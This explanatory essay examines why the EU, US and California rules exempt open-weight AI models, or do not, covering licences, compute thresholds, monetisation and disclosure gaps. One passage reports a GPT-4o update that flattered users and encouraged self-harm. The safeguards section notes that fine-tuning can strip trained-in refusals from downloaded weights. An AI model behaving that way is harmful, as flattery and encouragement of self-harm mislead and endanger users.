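# Why regulators exempt open AI models, and where the reasons fail

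## What open models are and why the law treats them more lightly

An open AI model is one that its developer has published for anyone to download, keep and run. With most well-known AI products, the company keeps the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written exemptions that reduce the requirements for developers who publish their models. Whether such an exemption makes sense depends on what is in the download, who handles it afterwards, and which protections stay behind with the developer.

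### Weights, downloads and services

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. They start out more or less random, and during training the developer's software adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well. Engineers and statutes also use the term "parameters", nearly all of which are weights. Anyone who has the weights and a modest amount of code that describes how to combine them can run the model and change it.

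An open model can fit in a file about the size of a big video game. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two models for download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller needs only 16 GB, which many laptops have.

With a closed model, the user never receives this file. The user's text goes to the developer's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists levels of access from most closed to most open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels offer access through one application, then through a programming interface that other software can call, then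 through an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The weights stay with the developer at all of these levels. At the last three levels, users can download the weights alone, then the weights with training data and code under some restrictions on use, then everything with no restrictions.

The big step on this ladder is from the fine-tuning interface to the download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a developer can do before that step: update its filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor use or shut the model down. Once someone else holds a copy, the developer can do none of this to that copy. A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and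 colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

"Open-weight" means only that anyone can download the model's weights. "Open-source" is a stricter term, and people disagree about how strict it should be. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make studying and modifying practical, the Initiative also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and a description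 of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Most published models fail this test because their developers don't release the data and the training code. Some also fail because of their licence. In April 2025 a group of members of the European Parliament complained that Meta called its Llama models open source while forbidding people to train other AI systems with them and requiring any highly successful business built on Llama to negotiate a special licence (Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues, 2025, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*).

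The law can use a different definition again. Under recital 102 of the EU AI Act (recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain their reasons), a free licence has to come with public weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. The recital does not list training data, so a model with a generous licence and secret training data can count as open under the Act but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition. The meaning of "open" in any statute or press release is therefore worth checking before relying on it.

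### The people in the chain

Suppose a laboratory trains a model and uploads the weights to the website Hugging Face. A start-up downloads the weights, fine-tunes them on court decisions and uploads the result under a new name. A law firm then runs that version to draft contracts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025.

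The laboratory is the original developer. Hugging Face is the host, which stores and distributes the files but usually has no part in making them. The start-up is a downstream modifier, and its version is a derivative of the original. The law firm is the deployer, which uses the model in its own work. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds the integrator, a company that builds someone else's model into a product, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. His scheme has no separate category for the host, although the host is often the only party besides the developer that a regulator can easily find.

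EU law makes the "provider" of a general-purpose model responsible for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Releasing a model for free still counts as placing it on the market. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines only if the modification is very large.

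One company can hold several of these roles, and with a closed model it often holds most of them. Even when it does not, every request passes through computers that the developer or its business partners run. People can modify and re-upload an open model many times, often in different countries. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to work out who is accountable when something goes wrong.

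### Two kinds of safeguard

Developers build safeguards against misuse in two places, one of which is the model's weights. During training, the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The developer may also remove dangerous material from the training text beforehand, as OpenAI did with hazardous biological knowledge for its gpt-oss models. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets these safeguards.

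Other safeguards are built into the service around the model. Filters check what users type and what the model outputs, staff and software look for patterns of abuse across accounts, and the company bans customers who break its rules. As the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, these safeguards work because the developer controls access. A downloaded copy of the model runs outside them. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which may well help an honest deployer, but a user who doesn't want the filter can leave it off.

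OpenAI publishes "system cards" for its services, but it called the gpt-oss document a "model card", explaining that other people would build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety. It warned that some of them would have to add safeguards to match the protections that customers of its services get automatically.

The trained-in safeguards are vulnerable too, because they are numbers in a file that the user now owns, and fine-tuning changes those numbers. The user might weaken the refusals on purpose, or by accident while training the model for something harmless.

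### Training compute

A law that treats powerful models differently from weak ones needs some way to tell them apart, preferably before anyone has been hurt. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on a pair of numbers. For language models there is a handy estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

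C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

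The European Commission (2025) works through an example in its guidelines for providers. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is a little under 10²³ FLOP, the threshold at which the Commission presumes that a model able to generate language is general-purpose. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the first, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and put it above the Commission's threshold.

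The word "active" matters for many recent models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. Part of the network in such a model consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and only a few of them run for any given token. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but it is meant for "dense" models, in which all parameters run every time. For mixture-of-experts models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, uses the number of active parameters instead. Only 5.1 billion of gpt-oss-120b's 116.8 billion parameters are active, so using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23, far outside the 30 per cent margin of error the Commission accepts.

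### Three reasons for asking less

The first reason is transparency. Regulators demand documentation from AI companies because outsiders can't inspect a closed model for themselves. When the weights are public, researchers can run whatever tests they like, including ones the developer never thought of or would rather not see. They can check the developer's claims against the model's behaviour. They can also study its internal workings, which is the purpose of some safety research and isn't possible through an interface. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers can attack the model with the same tools a real adversary would use. The AI Act takes a similar view. Recital 102 treats public weights, architecture and usage information as a high level of transparency, and recital 104 concludes that such models should get exceptions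 from the transparency rules. On this view, public access to the model is more useful than a technical file that only the regulator can read.

The second reason is what openness does for research, innovation and competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Published weights let a university or a small company begin where the developer stopped, adapt the model to a language that no large firm bothers with, or run it inside a hospital so that patient records never leave the building. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose argument is that this creates rivalry among cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders as well as among model developers, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Now add the cost of compliance. A company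 with paying customers can pass it on. A volunteer project or a non-profit laboratory that gives its model away cannot, and its cheapest way to comply is to publish nothing, at the expense of everybody who would have built on the model. During the negotiations over the AI Act, GitHub, in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, warned of this chilling effect if the law treated open projects like commercial products. The coalition behind Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* argued that the duties would put open developers at a structural disadvantage to large technology companies. (It did not ask for a full exemption, though. It wanted some of the requirements to apply only to commercial use.)

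Another reason to treat open models more lightly is that their developers lose control of them. Teichmann states the principle that the more control someone has over how an AI system is designed or works, the more responsibility they should bear for preventing harm. Once the weights are published, the original developer does not know who has them, cannot see what people do with them, and cannot repair or recall the copies. The signatories of the Microsoft letter, who want more open models, concede this. If a statute still orders the developer to monitor users or withdraw the model, the developer must either break the law from the first day or never publish, so the duty becomes a ban that no legislature voted for. It would be fairer and more useful to put the duty on the deployer, who can act on it, since the deployer chooses what the model is for and can have a person check its output. Sippel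 and colleagues describe Parliament's original bargain this way, with the open system itself exempt and compliance falling on those who use it.

### Three questions for the drafter

These are reasons to exempt open models from particular duties. A statute may contain a dozen duties with little in common, so a drafter has to consider each duty separately.

*Does openness already serve the duty's purpose?* To answer this, the drafter has to state the purpose, which is harder than it sounds. For a duty to give documentation to companies that build on the model, the drafter has to work out who reads the documentation, what they need to find out, and whether they could find it out from the weights and the published usage information. A duty to assess dangerous abilities before release has a different purpose, so it needs a separate answer.

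To judge whether a duty would destroy the benefits of openness, the drafter needs to know which developers would stop publishing and what other people would lose as a result. A complaint about the burden is not enough, because every duty imposes one. The developer's size matters, since a month of paperwork is trivial for Meta but may end a five-person project. The kind of duty matters too. For example, it is hard for a developer to check the identity of every user when anyone can copy the download and pass it on.

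*Can anyone carry the duty out?* Even if the developer has lost control of a model, those who modify, host or deploy it may still be able to carry out the duty. The answer also depends on whether the duty applies before or after release. Until release, the developer of an open model has as much control over it as the developer of a closed one, so a drafter should consider testing a model before publication separately from withdrawing it afterwards, even where the statute puts both in the same article.

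## Reading an exemption: who qualifies and which duties fall away

The EU AI Act has one exemption for open-source systems and another for open-source models. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is a working product built around a model, with an interface and whatever else people need to use it. A chatbot, for example, is a system built around a language model. The two exemptions waive different duties, so a developer who publishes both a system and a model has to check both.

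### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but with broad exceptions. A system loses the exemption if its provider markets it for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, or if it falls under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring. Under Article 50, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and AI-generated images, video and audio must carry labels.

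The exemption doesn't cover the high-risk rules, bans and labelling duties, which make up nearly everything the Act requires of AI systems. An open-source spam filter is exempt, but this makes little difference because a closed one has hardly any duties either. The main duty left to waive is Article 4, on how well a company's staff understand AI, and EU legislators weakened it in July 2026. White & Case's law firm alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies now have to support such understanding but no longer have to ensure it. A developer who reads only the first half of Article 2(12) could make an expensive mistake, because an open-source tool for ranking job applicants must still meet all the high-risk rules.

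### General-purpose models

The exemption for models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), does waive some duties. The table below combines the list of duties in the European Commission's FAQ with a comparison from the law firm Slaughter and May, *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*. The column for closed models covers only those without systemic risk. Open and closed models with systemic risk are subject to the same duties.

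| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
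| Appoint a representative in the EU, Art. 54 (non-EU providers only) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, how the developer trained and tested it, the data used, and the computing power and energy this took. The developer gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only on request. The information for companies that build on the model includes its intended tasks, instructions for integrating it, and where the training data came from.

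The third waiver, which frees developers from appointing an EU representative, is harder to explain. The transparency argument in recital 104 more or less works for the documentation duties, but a representative gives authorities somebody in the EU to contact about a developer based elsewhere, and publishing the weights doesn't do that. The other official reason, that open models help research and growth, fits a little better, since paying for a representative would be a nuisance for a small foreign project. But the waiver also covers large foreign companies, which could easily absorb the expense.

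Legislators kept two duties for all developers, the copyright policy and the training summary, because downloading a model reveals little about its training data. Someone who has the weights can't tell which books or websites the developer used, or whether it respected copyright holders who had opted out of data mining. Legislators rarely base an exemption, as they did here, on what openness does for a particular duty.

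Providers of the most capable models get no exemption and must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that their model has reached or will reach the compute threshold.

### The conditions on the licence

The exemption in Article 53(2) requires a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

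A licence qualifies only if it grants all four rights: access, use, modification and distribution. Access means that anyone can get the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety reasons, so long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Use means that the developer will not charge for using the model or invoke its intellectual property to restrict what people do with it. Everyone must also be free to modify the model and distribute the result. The licence may require credit for the original author, and it may require people who share a modified version to do so on the same terms (copyleft). Neither condition is required, so a licence that lets a start-up turn the model into a closed commercial product also qualifies.

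The guidelines are less clear about dangerous uses. In paragraph 80 the Commission allows no restrictions on use beyond those about credit and terms of sharing. In paragraph 84 it lets developers forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate, objective and doesn't single out particular users. Paragraph 84 only makes sense as an exception to paragraph 80. A licence that forbids, say, running a power grid with the model could then count as open under the AI Act, even though it would fail the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use the system for any purpose. It is unclear how broad such restrictions can be, but a ban on "harmful" uses that lets the developer decide later what is harmful would be hard to defend as objective.

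The usage information that the developer publishes with the weights and architecture must cover the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product. The developer doesn't have to publish its own safety test results.

### What counts as making money

The European Commission's *Recital 103* page reproduces the legislators' explanation that AI components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exceptions. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not contain this condition themselves. Under the recital, monetising includes providing technical support or other services related to the component, and using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Uploading a model to an open repository such as Hugging Face is not monetisation in itself,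 and neither are transactions between microenterprises, roughly businesses with fewer than ten staff.

Read literally, the recital would disqualify a company that gives its model away and sells optional support, which is one of the oldest ways to make a living from open-source software. The Commission is more lenient in its guidelines and objects to paid support only if people need it to use the model. It also allows paid plug-ins and a premium version with advanced features. A developer does not qualify if it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, or if the model can be used only on the developer's own website and that website charges or shows advertisements. It seems to follow that a company can publish its weights and also sell access to the same model on its own servers, since anyone who doesn't want to pay can download it.

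The Commission is stricter than the recital about personal data. If people have to provide personal data to get the model, the developer may use that data only for the model's security and may not profit from it. The recital also allows uses for compatibility and interoperability. A download form that asks for a name and an email address may be legitimate user verification, but the developer could lose the exemption if the sales team gets the data.

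A company that earns its money from optional support contracts is relying on a non-binding document, whose interpretation of a recital is more generous than the recital's wording suggests. Recitals don't create duties by themselves, but the Court uses them to interpret the articles. A drafter who wants such companies to qualify should say so in the article.

### Three licences

Apache 2.0 and MIT, standard software licences that many AI developers also use, both meet the licence condition because they let anyone use, change, share and sell the work. MIT requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, while Apache also grants patent rights and requires people to mark the files they have changed. A model must meet other conditions too. If a developer uploads weights under MIT with an empty description page, the model isn't exempt because the developer hasn't published any usage information.

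Meta's licence for its Llama models fails. It is free for almost everyone, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model has to ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The Commission gives this type of clause as an example of a disqualifying restriction. It also treats charging for use above a certain scale as monetisation. Only a handful of companies in the world are that big, and one might think that the exemption should hold for everybody else. But the Act exempts the provider of a model, and the provider has released it either on open terms or not. One clause aimed at a few rivals is enough to bring back all the documentation. (For the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, Meta's use policy goes further and withholds the licence from people and companies based in the EU.)

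A research-only licence doesn't qualify either, which looks perverse. A university group might choose one to stop companies from building products on a model it has barely tested, and it would then have more paperwork than a group that lets anyone do anything with its model. The Act does exclude models used for research before they are put on the market, but this doesn't help the group, because offering the weights for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market.

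Most academic groups don't need the exemption because their models fall below the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission first proposed a different value. It then noticed that research groups and non-profits had trained the smaller models on its reference list purely for research, and decided that such models were not representative of those the Act is for. A group below the threshold usually has no duties to be exempted from, so its choice of licence doesn't matter here.

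### Stretching the label

A firm doesn't have to apply for the exemption. It decides for itself that it qualifies and doesn't write the documents, and the AI Office may not find out unless it looks. Firms are therefore tempted to stretch the word "open", a practice known as openwashing, which worried the MEPs who complained about Llama in 2025. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) surveyed more than 45 generative systems on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licensing. It found that many systems advertised as open source were open-weight at best, and that many providers withheld information about their data, which shielded them from scrutiny. It warned against relying on a single feature, such as the licence, to decide whether a model is open.

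The Commission's list of disqualifying clauses covers the crudest abuse, a restrictive licence labelled as open source. It does little about a firm that meets every condition and still keeps the important information secret. Such a firm can release a model's weights under Apache 2.0 with a decent usage guide and say nothing about its training methods. It can also publish a small model to attract developers and keep its best one closed. This is legal, and arguably what legislators intended, since the closed model has its own duties. A worse abuse would be to write a clause against competitors and call it a safety restriction. The only defence against that is the Commission's requirement that such restrictions be objective and proportionate, which is untested.

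*On the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine whether a stricter definition of open source would help. In the game, a developer decides how open to make a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm fine-tunes it for a particular field. A regulator sets how open a model must be to count as open source and how heavy the penalty is for falling short. The initial quality of the general-purpose model determines whether the regulator can change the developer's decision more by raising the standard or by raising the penalty.

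A cruder version of the trade-off is enough for a drafter to see the danger. Let S be what a firm saves by qualifying, and D what it loses by disclosing what the definition requires. The firm has a reason to qualify when

D < S.

A stricter definition raises D. Some firms will disclose more to keep the exemption, and others will give it up. In the EU, S is the cost of preparing two sets of documents and, for foreign firms, appointing a representative. That is a lot for five volunteers but very little for a large company, whose training data may be among its most valuable secrets. If the EU's definition also required developers to publish training data, large developers would probably give up the exemption, write the documents and keep the data secret. The change may be worth making because the label would be more accurate, but it would be a poor way to get the data published.

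### After August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now demand information, test a model, and require the provider to fix or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover of €500 million or less, which could be many times a small laboratory's budget. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

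An exempt developer can still be fined over its copyright policy or training summary. A developer that wrongly thought it was exempt is in more trouble, because it probably lacks technical documentation, information for companies building on the model and, if it is foreign, a representative.

The EU's amendments to the AI Act came into force six days before the fines began. The amending regulation, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, does not change Article 2(12). Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 53 to 55 are also unchanged. Companies can sign codes of practice to show that they comply, but under the amended Article 56 the Commission can no longer make such a code generally valid by a formal act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still mention that power.

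The amendments still affect open developers, because they add two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that create child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans apply from 2 December 2026. Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5, so each new ban narrows the exemption even though its text stays the same. The bans cover systems built to produce such images, and also any system that foreseeably produces them without significant technical modification, if it lacks reasonable safeguards. A developer who publishes an image generator with no safeguards under an MIT licence may therefore fall under the bans.

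The amendments also restate an older rule, Article 25(4), which requires a company that makes a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components, so that it gets the information and technical help it needs to comply. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, that exception means a laboratory that publishes a language model would need a written agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk product, including companies it has never heard of. This is impossible when anyone can download the model. There is time to fix the problem because the European Union has postponed this part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

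### The American review

In the United States, the federal exemption is from a review that is voluntary on paper. President Trump signed the order behind the review, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under section 3, officials develop a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the section to create a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models, and it does not distinguish between open and closed models.

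Officials apparently added the distinction over the summer. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House went through the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. Three unnamed people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. The exemption may not be permanent. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that government advisers told the companies that they would not test open-weight models for the time being. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that the government might review them later if their capabilities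 jump.

All of this comes from people who were present or had spoken to someone who was. As of 10 September, the White House still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check how it defines an open-weight model, whether a licence like Llama's would matter, or why the exemption exists.

It is hard to think of a good reason for the exemption. The order already sorts models by their cyber capabilities, so a weak open model would escape review anyway. The exemption matters only for an open model that is good enough at hacking to cross the threshold, and nobody can undo the release of such a model. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. This may explain why officials felt no urgency, but it does not justify exempting an open model that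 catches up.

The exemption may also matter more than the word "voluntary" suggests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a model as a national security risk. The same report says that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its models offline, and OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request.

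### California makes no exemption

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no exemption for open models. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers must publish a report on each new model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

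The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which plainly includes publishing weights for download. A developer's duties depend on the size of the model and of the company, so a small non-profit with an enormous model has lighter duties than Meta would, whether or not either publishes the weights.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. This duty lapses once a company puts its weights on the internet, because they are no longer "unreleased" and nobody needs to steal them. The framework's other duties still apply.

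## Checking whether published weights do the work of documentation

The EU AI Act excuses developers of open models from preparing two sets of documents, one for the AI Office and one for companies that build on the model. The main justification comes from recital 102, under which publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information counts as a high level of transparency. This makes the documents look redundant.

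The argument for waiving documentation works only if the published material contains what the documents would have contained. In recital 104 of the EU AI Act, legislators acknowledge that this isn't always true for training data, so they kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training data summary. They could have said the same about the training process, its energy use and the developer's own tests, but they waived the documents on all three.

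According to the European Commission's *Recital 101* page, companies that build on a general-purpose model need to understand it well, both to integrate it into their products and to meet their own legal duties. The documents for these companies are meant to provide that understanding, so weights can replace them only if a company can learn the same things from the weights.

### Why weights are not source code

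The term "open source" comes from software, and so does much of the intuition behind the exemption. Programmers write source code in languages that other programmers can read. A reader can find the lines that check passwords and work out what happens when a password is wrong, even in a case that nobody has tried. Code can be obscure, and serious bugs sometimes go unnoticed for years, but programmers can still learn how a program behaves by reading its code.

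Nobody wrote the numbers in a weights file, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. A large model has billions of these numbers, without comments, and no single line contains the rule for refusing a request about explosives. To find out how the model responds to such a request, a researcher has to send one and look at the answer, and still has to guess how the model would respond to different wording.

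*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares training to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by permanently discarding some of its information. It also compares a trained model to a cake, because nobody can take a cake apart and be sure of all the ingredients and how the baker combined them. One of its examples is that some chatbots use the word "delve" unusually often, which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. Anyone with the weights can measure how often a model uses the word, but explaining why is mostly guesswork without the training data.

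The difference also matters to people who want to change a model. The usual definition of open-source software requires a company to publish the code in the form that programmers prefer for making changes, not just the finished program. Nobel and colleagues argue that Meta's Llama 3.2 fails this requirement. Its weights are enough for fine-tuning, but nobody can use them to retrain the model from scratch on better data. Apple could build Darwin, the core of its Mac operating system, from other people's published source code, but nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

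They conclude that an open-weight model can't have a true fork, meaning an independent version that develops in its own direction. This is slightly overstated, because a company with enough money can keep training an open model on a lot of new text and take it far from the original. But the new version would still build on the original training data, which the company has never seen. If that data contained something harmful, the company might not know what to look for.

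### What a downloader can recover

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum content of the technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for companies building on the model. The table covers the main items. Its rows on tests and limits come from Article 53 itself, which requires both in addition to what the annexes list.

| Item | Required in | What a downloader can find out | What only the developer can supply |
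|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | XI, XII | Practically everything, from the weights and the code that runs them | The reasons for the design |
| Types and maximum length of input and output | XI, XII | Nearly everything, by running the model | Little |
| Intended tasks | XI, XII | What the model can do | What the developer built it to do |
| Instructions and tools for integration | XI, XII | A good deal, by trial and error | Recommended settings and software |
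| Capabilities and limits | Art. 53(1)(b) | Any strengths and failures that turn up in testing | Failures the developer already knows about |
| Tests and results | Art. 53(1)(a) | Results of new tests | Which tests the developer ran before release, and what it found |
| Training process | XI | Hints at most | Stages, methods and main decisions |
| Training data | XI, XII | Some memorised passages | Sources, selection and filtering |
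| Computing power and training time | XI | The number of parameters, which is half of the calculation | The number of training tokens, and the time |
| Energy | XI | The electricity needed to run the model | The electricity that training took |

A downloader can find out most of what is in the first five rows, but very little about how the developer made the model. They can sometimes fill in part of the row on training data, because models memorise some of their training text. If a novelist gets a model to recite several pages of their novel word for word, the novel or long extracts from it were almost certainly in the training data. If the model can't recite the novel, the novelist has learned almost nothing and can't rule out that the developer used it, because a model may train on a text without memorising it.

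Computing power, one of the rows in the table, affects whether a model is exempt, because the exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute formula uses the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. A downloader can work out the first but not the second, because a model's file is the same size however long the developer trained it. The downloader can't estimate tokens from parameters either, because the ratio varies too much. In the two examples in the Commission's guidelines, one developer used about 870 training tokens per parameter and the other used 60,000.

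An outsider can't tell from the weights alone whether an open model is still below the threshold. The technical documentation would include the training compute, but the exemption waives that documentation. Developers who cross the threshold have to notify the Commission, so it relies on them to report themselves, and they lose the exemption by doing so. Some large developers publish the number of training tokens anyway, which lets outsiders calculate the compute for their models, but the exemption doesn't require this.

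### What open developers disclose

The gaps in the table wouldn't matter much in practice if developers who publish weights also published everything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether they do. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model: 34 on the resources that went into it, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreeing on 89.4 per cent of them, and the companies could then object. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had made several indicators stricter.

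The five companies with open main models averaged about 50, against about 35 for the eight closed developers. This is weak support for the transparency argument, because most of the gap comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history. The other four open developers averaged only about 39. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scored 66, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which are among the most influential open developers in the world, averaged 30. Writer, which does not release its weights, scored 72.

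The scores by topic are more useful to a drafter than the totals. The table gives the percentage of indicators that the three big open developers and three well-known closed ones satisfied.

| Topic | Alibaba (open) | DeepSeek (open) | Meta (open) | Anthropic (closed) | Google (closed) | OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
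| How the company acquired its data | 17 | 17 | 33 | 25 | 33 | 8 |
| Size and content of the data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training compute and energy | 11 | 44 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Risks | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

The three open developers are far ahead on basic information such as size and architecture, but a downloader could have found out most of this without their help. They are mostly behind on risks and safeguards. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release: two open developers (AI21 Labs and IBM) and two closed ones (Anthropic and OpenAI). IBM was the only company to release code for training its model, and only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power and energy training took.

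Thirteen companies are a small sample, and every open developer automatically gets a point because one of the 100 indicators is whether the weights are public. A bias in the other direction is probably more important, because Wan and colleagues left out universities and non-profits, some of which publish their training data and code along with the weights. The Index therefore shows how transparent companies with open models are, and there could be much better evidence for exempting people who publish everything.

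The Index can't yet show whether the surviving duty to publish a training summary works, because it covers models that were on the market by May 2025, and their developers have until August 2027 to comply. For now, its scores show what companies disclose about their data voluntarily. The average score on the size and content of the data was 15 per cent, the lowest for any topic, and eight companies satisfied none of the five indicators. Smaller developers don't seem to do better. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in AI supply chains, found that only 7.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have their training data listed in metadata, the standard fields that software can search.

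### Model cards and missing licences

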